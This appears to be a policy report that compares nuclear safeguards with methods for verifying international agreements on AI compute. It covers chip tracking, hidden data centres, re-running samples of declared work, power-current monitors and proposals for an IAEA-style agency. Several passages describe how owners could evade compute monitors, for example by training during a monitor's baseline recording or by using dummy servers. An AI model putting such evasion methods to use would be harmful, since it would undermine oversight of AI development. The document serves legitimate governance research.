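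Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the camera has recorded nobody opening the store, inspectors can still trust their last count of the material inside. They call this continuity of knowledge. If they lose it, they have to measure all the material again, which is possible only if they can find the material.

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a country would need for one bomb, before the country could turn it into a weapon. The time allowed is shorter for material that needs less processing.

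| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 12 months |

Critics think these goals are too generous. Baker reports estimates that a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much material, and notes that modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the agency set its time limits.

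Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they sample. In a store of 1,000 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kg could empty four cans. Inspectors would have to check about 440 cans at random for a 90 percent chance of picking an empty one, but a quick weighing would be enough to reveal it. The thief could instead take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. Detecting the smaller losses requires more sensitive instruments, but inspectors would need to check only about 55 cans at random for the same chance of finding one. They therefore measure many containers roughly and a few precisely.

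Sampling works much less well in a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, because there are no cans to count until the end of the process. Inspectors calculate what is missing from a balance:

unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

Because measurements have errors, the amount of material unaccounted for is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has stolen anything. A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, would have an uncertainty of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, if its measurements had a standard error of 1 percent. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft, with false alarms in only 5 percent of years without theft, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kg.

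Monthly balances help because the plant handles only about 670 kg in a month, which reduces the error to 6.7 kg. But inspectors could still reliably detect only thefts of about 22 kg or more, and a patient thief could take less than a kilogram each month. Detecting the loss of 8 kg over a full year from the accounts alone would require reducing the error to about 0.03 percent.

The IAEA adds cameras, seals and automatic instruments to make up for this. They can show that nobody took plutonium out by an unusual route, but they don't reduce the uncertainty in the balance. Safeguards are therefore considerably weaker at a large reprocessing plant than at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in numbered assemblies.

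No government is known to have exploited this weakness. Baker finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards in about 50 years. The safeguards may have deterred diversion, but a government that wants a bomb can also avoid the declared plants.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, Iraq worked on uranium enrichment in undeclared facilities while belonging to the NPT. Inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order, but some of the undeclared facilities were in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers to search the country, which exposed the programme.

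In August 1990 Iraq also started a crash programme to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the work before anyone had extracted the uranium. Routine inspections might have revealed that fuel was missing, though perhaps too late to stop Iraq from making a bomb.

The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, mainly because the standard safeguards agreement was designed around declared material and gave inspectors little practical means of looking for anything else. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol to close the gap. A state that accepts it must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal past nuclear work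 even after a clean-up.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but more than half of the NPT's non-nuclear members have accepted it, including most of those with large nuclear industries. Even under the Protocol, the agency depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services, because inspectors need a reason to look in a particular place. Baker considers these tips irreplaceable. Governments with strong intelligence services therefore have a great deal of influence over where inspectors go, which gives other governments a reason to distrust the choice of sites.

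The protocol's record looks good but is short. It helped inspectors find undeclared activities in Iran and small past experiments in South Korea and Egypt. No country is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying it, but probably few have tried, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that inspectors would find such a plant.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three inspections a year on Soviet territory as part of a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States had first asked for about 20 and now wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs, so inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union saw these visits as opportunities for spying.

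Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from seismology. An example with invented figures shows why the difference between three and seven visits mattered less than it seemed. If 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would have about a 4 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would have a 10 percent chance. If better instruments reduced the suspicious tremors to ten, three visits would have a 30 percent chance. Inspectors with good intelligence would do better than random choice, but improving the instruments would still have helped far more than four extra visits.

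The two governments failed to agree on this and other details. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests. They carried out more than a thousand of those over the next three decades.

Seismologists gradually solved much of the problem. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than anyone can drill. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing a detection system before governments agreed to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. About 300 of its stations now monitor waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's tests,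 including the first, in 2006, whose yield was below one kiloton.

A tester can still muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. During the long dispute over a complete ban, opponents assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity and hide the work. Very small tests are still hard to identify even without a cavity, and the United States has accused both Russia and China of carrying them out. The CTBT provides for inspections to settle such cases if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve. But the treaty is not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

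### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of a failure to act. It accepted safeguards in 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Within months, inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images pointed to two sites where it might have hidden the waste. The IAEA asked to inspect the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council that April.

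The inspectors had therefore raised the alarm 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but it collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and left the NPT. Later sanctions did not stop its programme, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

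North Korea has admitted no IAEA inspectors since 2009, but outsiders can see some of what it builds. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, described a new extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant whose exterior was finished by the end of October, according to An Ninh Thủ Đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. Better detection alone would make little difference there.

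### Iran

Iran is harder to classify, because inspectors detected a great deal before they lost access. They found traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and monitoring that went beyond the Additional Protocol. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment the agreement required. The IAEA (2025) said that it could never fill the gap in its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

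Inspectors still visited Iran's declared facilities almost daily. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for new inspections that September, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

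The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the first attacks began, and it had verified all but 8 kg. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report by the IAEA, states that the agency no longer knows the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran did let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power station in early June.

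In November 2026, the agency still did not know the exact location of an Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing started. Grossi also reported in November 2026 that the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, which does not mean the agency found that Iran had diverted any.

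Diplomatic action was slow and had little effect. On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). The UK government (2026) argued that the board had been giving Iran extra time for more than a year and that Iran's cooperation had not improved. Eight days after the vote, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

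Iran replies that its attackers bombed facilities under safeguards and then blamed Iran for the disruption. The nearly daily visits did end with the attacks. But Iran had already been reducing inspectors' access for four years, and the attacks do not explain why it has kept inspectors out of sites that were not bombed. The IAEA calls the situation unprecedented but says Iran's obligations remain in force.

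Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Whether or not the accusation is true, a government that expects more bombing has good reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's known enrichment plants, but they left inspectors unable to check what had survived. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

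### How common is strong verification?

Most arms control agreements have had much weaker verification than these nuclear ones. In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students met for two days at Uppsala University to analyse the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of agreements. Several teams published short accounts of their results, which are useful as a first look at the data, but the teams had little time to check them.

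In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues looked at 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and concluded that such agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable.

The drop is plausible. The main US–Russian nuclear treaty of the 2000s, signed in Moscow in 2002, had no verification measures of its own. But the team uses "independent" loosely. It defines the term as checking by an outside body such as the IAEA, then gives as examples the INF Treaty and START, whose parties inspected each other, and SALT, which had no inspections. A count of new agreements also leaves out the expansion of existing systems. Dozens of countries brought Additional Protocols into force during the 2000s, which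 gave IAEA inspectors access to more places.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties did their own inspecting 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international organisation about 47 percent of the time. Those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did, probably largely because of their workload. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities and could not station thirty people outside each.

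*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of verification measures, how much inspectors may see and whether a government can refuse them. START I came first with 58.69, followed by New START with 56.84, the INF Treaty with 53.74 and the 2015 Iran agreement with 48.82. The treaty banning biological weapons scored only 18.82, although the team classes it as a high-risk agreement. The team chose how much weight to give each feature, so small differences in score mean little. The scores also reflect what an agreement provides for, which can differ greatly from what happens. New START ranks second although no inspections took place under it in its last five years.

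## How could an agreement on advanced AI be verified?

Governments would first have to decide what to check. They could limit the computing power used to train a model, restrict what a data centre may run, or let companies deploy only models that have passed agreed tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), argues that much of the work is the same whichever rule governments choose. Inspectors would have to confirm that the owners of large computing clusters describe their work truthfully and that the work follows the rules. They would also have to confirm that known data centres do nothing undeclared and that nobody has a hidden one.

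A limit on training is the easiest of these rules to state as a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set number of arithmetic operations. The strictest ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, and the two most lenient start at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

Inspectors can't see operations, but they can look for the chips that perform them. Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need

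10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

The table repeats the sum for other limits, assuming 10 megawatts of power for every 10,000 chips.

| Total operations | Chips, over 90 days | Power for those chips | Chips, over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | 790 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | 7,900 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | 79,000 |

A developer that spreads a training run over a year needs only a quarter as many chips as one that finishes the same run in three months. Inspectors would therefore have to track a site's total computation over time as well as its size.

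The amount of computing is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but MIRI's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule.

### Why most proposals count chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because secret sites may be hard to detect and several small ones can work together as one large one. But chips come from very few places. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material.

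AI chips are harder to track than uranium, however. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. A chip in a lorry emits nothing that would reveal it. Inspectors can also confirm that plutonium isn't in a bomb by checking that it is still in storage, but a chip that is still in its rack may have spent the past month on a banned training run. They therefore have to check how each chip has been used as well as where it is. If a banned run succeeds, seizing the chips won't recover any model weights that the owner has already copied.

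Chips are easier to track than nuclear material in one respect. They come in whole units with serial numbers, so counting them involves none of the measurement error that makes plutonium so hard to account for at a large reprocessing plant. Advanced chips also hold a secret cryptographic key that can be used to prove their identity.

The nuclear comparison is weakest for rules about what a model can do, because AI has no measure like uranium enrichment. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), inspectors can measure physical things without matching their capabilities, but they need abilities comparable to an AI system's to judge what it can do. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could show that the model a company deploys is the one inspectors tested. They are much less confident that the tests would reveal the properties that matter.

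### Where are the chips?

The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch has found the physical locations of only about 15 percent of the chips.

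*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways for the United States to check what happens to the chips it exports and rates three as highly effective.

Inspectors could visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with a register, but an owner might fool them. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels to replace the missing equipment during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work.

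Officials could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. The embassy or consulate would need staff who could recognise fake chips.

The third method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the reference servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small next to chipmakers' profits. But the method can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse, and anyone who extracted a chip's key or took over a reference server could fake the chip's location.

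The industry has disagreed in public about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the checks in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, unproven and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, but on 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher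 curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

These measures would let one country police its own exports. A treaty would require much more. The United States would have to account for the chips in its own data centres, and China for those its factories make.

### Finding hidden data centres

Cooling equipment makes a large data centre hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for reading satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container and use about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, so power records wouldn't reveal them either.

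They conclude that, as limits fall, the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first. They think that if a government were actively hiding its chips, outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. The 32,000 chips in the example above are within that range. This conclusion is based on published methods, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

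### What are known chips doing?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle confirm compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view | Severe security problems; owners may have to replace older chips |
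| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work explains all the computing | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
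| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose false claims | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | May need no cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

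Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers may also be less independent than they appear. Network taps and outside sensors rely on a trusted computing cluster to analyse what they record, so a flaw in the cluster could defeat both. A government that controls a site can also both pressure its staff and tamper with its equipment.

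Rewards might persuade more people to report violations. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected for chip smuggling, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A reward is worth much less to an engineer on a secret government project, who might go to prison for reporting a violation.

The technical layers have to reveal a violation without exposing the owner's secrets, a trade-off that has blocked other arms control agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would sit where a data centre's cables connect to the outside world. It would calculate hashes of all the data going in or out. Hashes are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The other country would receive only the fingerprints,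 but it could later pick some and require the owner to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to inspectors.

Optical splitters would let the owner see exactly what the device sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor built by the other. The device should make it very hard to send the finished weights from a hidden training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a drive.

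### Re-running a sample

If an owner says it used its chips for a month to train a particular model, a verifier can rerun part of that training and check whether the results match. Rerunning all of it would take as much computing as the original training, so the verifier would choose parts at random.

If a fraction *p* of chips are being misused and the verifier makes *k* random checks, the chance of finding at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 1 percent of chips misused and 300 checks, this is

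1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 95 percent.

If the share of chips used for cheating stays the same, the total number of chips makes almost no difference to this result, which is why sampling is attractive for very large data centres. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet, so detecting it takes more checks. If a country has 10 million AI chips, the 32,000 needed for the example run are 0.32 percent of them, and a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 935 checks, which is still manageable.

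The calculation assumes that every check of a misused chip exposes the misuse. If only half of them do, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding a case when 1 percent of chips are misused. AI chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same computation, so verifiers have to accept small mismatches, and a cheat could try to exploit that tolerance to hide something. Random sampling also cannot find chips missing from the register.

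Verifiers also have to show that the computing time they can't account for is too short for a violation. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of the work at a site with 100,000 chips. The other 10 percent could amount to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is below a limit of 10²⁶, but over a year it could reach nearly 1.3 × 10²⁶ and exceed the limit.

All this requires a place where both governments are willing to run the owner's code and data. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". The owner has to believe it won't leak secrets, and the verifier has to believe the owner hasn't rigged it.

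### When fewer chips are enough

A fixed limit becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the number needed halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, well within a limit set just below 10²⁶. A developer could then train it in 90 days with about 8,000 chips, too few for satellites to find the site reliably. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips needed further.

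One answer is to lower the limit, and Baker recommends updating it as algorithms improve. A proposal by Aaron Scher and others, which Koopmanschap and Barten review, starts with very low limits. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor both training above 10²² operations and groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. But limits that low would bring many universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

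It would also make secret sites almost impossible to find from outside, so enforcement would depend on tracking chips from the factory and collecting those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would remain much more effective than searching, because officials would follow each chip individually, however small the site. Governments could also restrict research into more efficient training, but nobody knows how much that would slow progress.

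Splitting a training run between sites creates a similar problem. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could complete the example run, each using only about 5 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together constantly send each other large updates to its weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

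Slowing the connections between computers would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But researchers are also finding ways to train models while exchanging much less data. As they succeed, inspectors would have to slow the connections further, which would eventually interfere with legitimate uses.

### What researchers have built and tested

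Most tests so far have been small. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model, then had software flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 periods of training he had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

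The monitor's weakness is that it learns what is normal from a recording of permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor will later miss training without any warning. Kimpson also didn't test an owner who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the monitor. He cites two earlier studies from 2026 that taught software to recognise training from examples. They identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but in one, detection fell to 43 percent against a disguise the software had not seen before.

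Kimpson's monitor, tested on one chip, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre did the same, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Inspectors could look for thousands of chips raising the alarm together, as they would during a large training run, but nobody has shown that this works at scale.

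Companies are now testing larger systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's pilot system for re-running declared work, which uses network taps on a rack of H200s. This is Amodo's own account, and it gives no results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the tests and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more useful than a company's own demonstration.

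According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a way to check data confidentially, in which each party could inspect a piece of code and then run it on data that the others never saw. The partners were cooperative, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how well the method would work with a hostile government.

Other proposals have not been built. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small engineering team could build a demonstration version of their device in a few months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could in principle assemble from standard parts and add to existing chips, but its designers want critics to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

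### What could start first

Scher and Thiergart said in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but they were still hopeful because inspectors with enough access often don't need advanced technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, a strict agreement could require the owner to switch them off, which is much easier to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, similarly concludes that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

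Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for measures that need less cooperation. She compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions and discusses three in detail. She rates a public database of open sources, such as company announcements, research papers and shipping records, as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating. The companies already publish information about new models, but they decide what to include. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one.

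Her ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. A public database would probably miss a secret government project. Of the three tools, the inventory is the closest to the chip register that most proposals depend on, and also the least feasible.

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. To prepare, he wrote, researchers would have to develop a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what their owners do with them. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could extend quickly in a crisis.

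The tests have been small, so the first preparation is still unfinished. On the second, Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. American chip tracking could provide some of the technology for a first AI verification system. But it gives China no way to check American data centres, so the two governments would still have to negotiate the access a joint system needs.

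## Should there be an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA?

Someone would have to employ the inspectors who count chips and re-run samples of the chips' work, and the IAEA is the organisation people most often propose to copy. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, notes that Sam Altman cited it as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on it. Two arms control specialists, Afina and Lewis (2023), disagreed in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The IAEA's members mostly joined for reasons other than inspection, and it has little power to act on what its inspectors find, though both supporters and critics of the idea tend to think of it as a team of inspectors.

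### How the IAEA works

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 with two tasks. It helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and electricity, and it checks that they don't use it for bombs. Most governments join for help with anything from radiotherapy to nuclear power plants. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy says they are "in it for the carrots". The two tasks conflict to some extent, since every reactor the agency helps to build is one more for it to inspect. But far fewer countries would pay for inspections if the agency didn't also offer help.

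The IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors takes most of the important decisions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The agency's full membership, 178 states in 2024, fills the other 22 by electing countries for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. Each board member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing a director general takes two-thirds, or 24 votes if all 35 members vote. Those 13 countries could therefore block a candidate by voting together, but they would be five votes short of a simple majority.

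The IAEA's regular budget is between €400 million and €500 million a year, and somewhat more than a third of it pays for safeguards. That is cheap for a worldwide inspection system. But the United States contributes about a quarter of the budget, and the agency is vulnerable if it loses the support of a large contributor.

If the Board decides that a country has broken its obligations, it can withdraw the agency's help and report the country to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

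This procedure has had very different results in Iran. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites there. Inspectors confirmed violations, the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, and no permanent member vetoed the sanctions that followed. Those sanctions helped to bring about the 2015 agreement. After the Board's second report, in September 2026, the permanent members no longer wanted the same outcome, and Russia and China used their vetoes.

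### The main proposals

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. They proposed an international authority that would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict what its developers released. They wanted this authority to deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to each country. They did not settle who would belong to it or what would happen to a government that refused to cooperate.

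Lewis Ho and colleagues divided the work among four possible bodies later that year. A scientific panel would build agreement about the risks, a second organisation would set standards and check that countries followed them, a partnership would spread access to useful AI, and a joint project would do safety research. If the bodies were separate, a dispute over inspections would not have to stop the scientific work. But separation would weaken the bargain on which the IAEA depends, because countries could receive the help without accepting inspections.

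Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that led to the IAEA. Under the proposal, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny chips to states that did not join. Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed "NPT+" the same year. It would limit how many states have advanced AI, add rules on how they use it, and share the benefits with other states.

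Governments could set up a joint laboratory to do the most dangerous AI research in one secure place, and ban that research everywhere else. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) traces one version of this idea to Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, who compared the laboratory to an island. Demis Hassabis has supported another version, a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The name is misleading because CERN publishes its results and does no military research, while this laboratory would have to guard its model weights. It is closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Governments would have to decide whose territory to put it on, and the host could seize it. They would also still need inspectors to check that nobody was running a rival project.

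The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would restrict AI development the most. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the low compute limits that Aaron Scher and his co-authors propose, and would outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check. People could keep using current AI systems. The drafters think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

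| Proposal | Who takes part | What it restricts | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not settled | Projects above a threshold of capability or compute | Lower existential risk |
| Ho and colleagues | May differ between four bodies | Advanced AI that fails common standards | Research and access to AI |
| Chips for Peace | States that regulate their own frontier AI | Supply of chips to outsiders | Chips and a share of AI's benefits |
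| NPT+ | A few states with advanced AI, many without | Spread of advanced AI and some uses of it | A share of AI's benefits |
| Joint laboratory | States that share the facility | The same research anywhere else | The laboratory's results |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the US and China | Large training runs and some research | Protection from superintelligence |

### What Altman, Hassabis and Amodei asked for in 2026

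At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman repeated that the world may need "something like the IAEA" and wanted it to be able to respond rapidly, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. In June and July, the heads of the other two companies published more detailed plans, which started with American regulation.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei modelled his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would check AI models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He thought the most powerful systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aeroplanes and need stricter rules, but he didn't want to write those rules yet.

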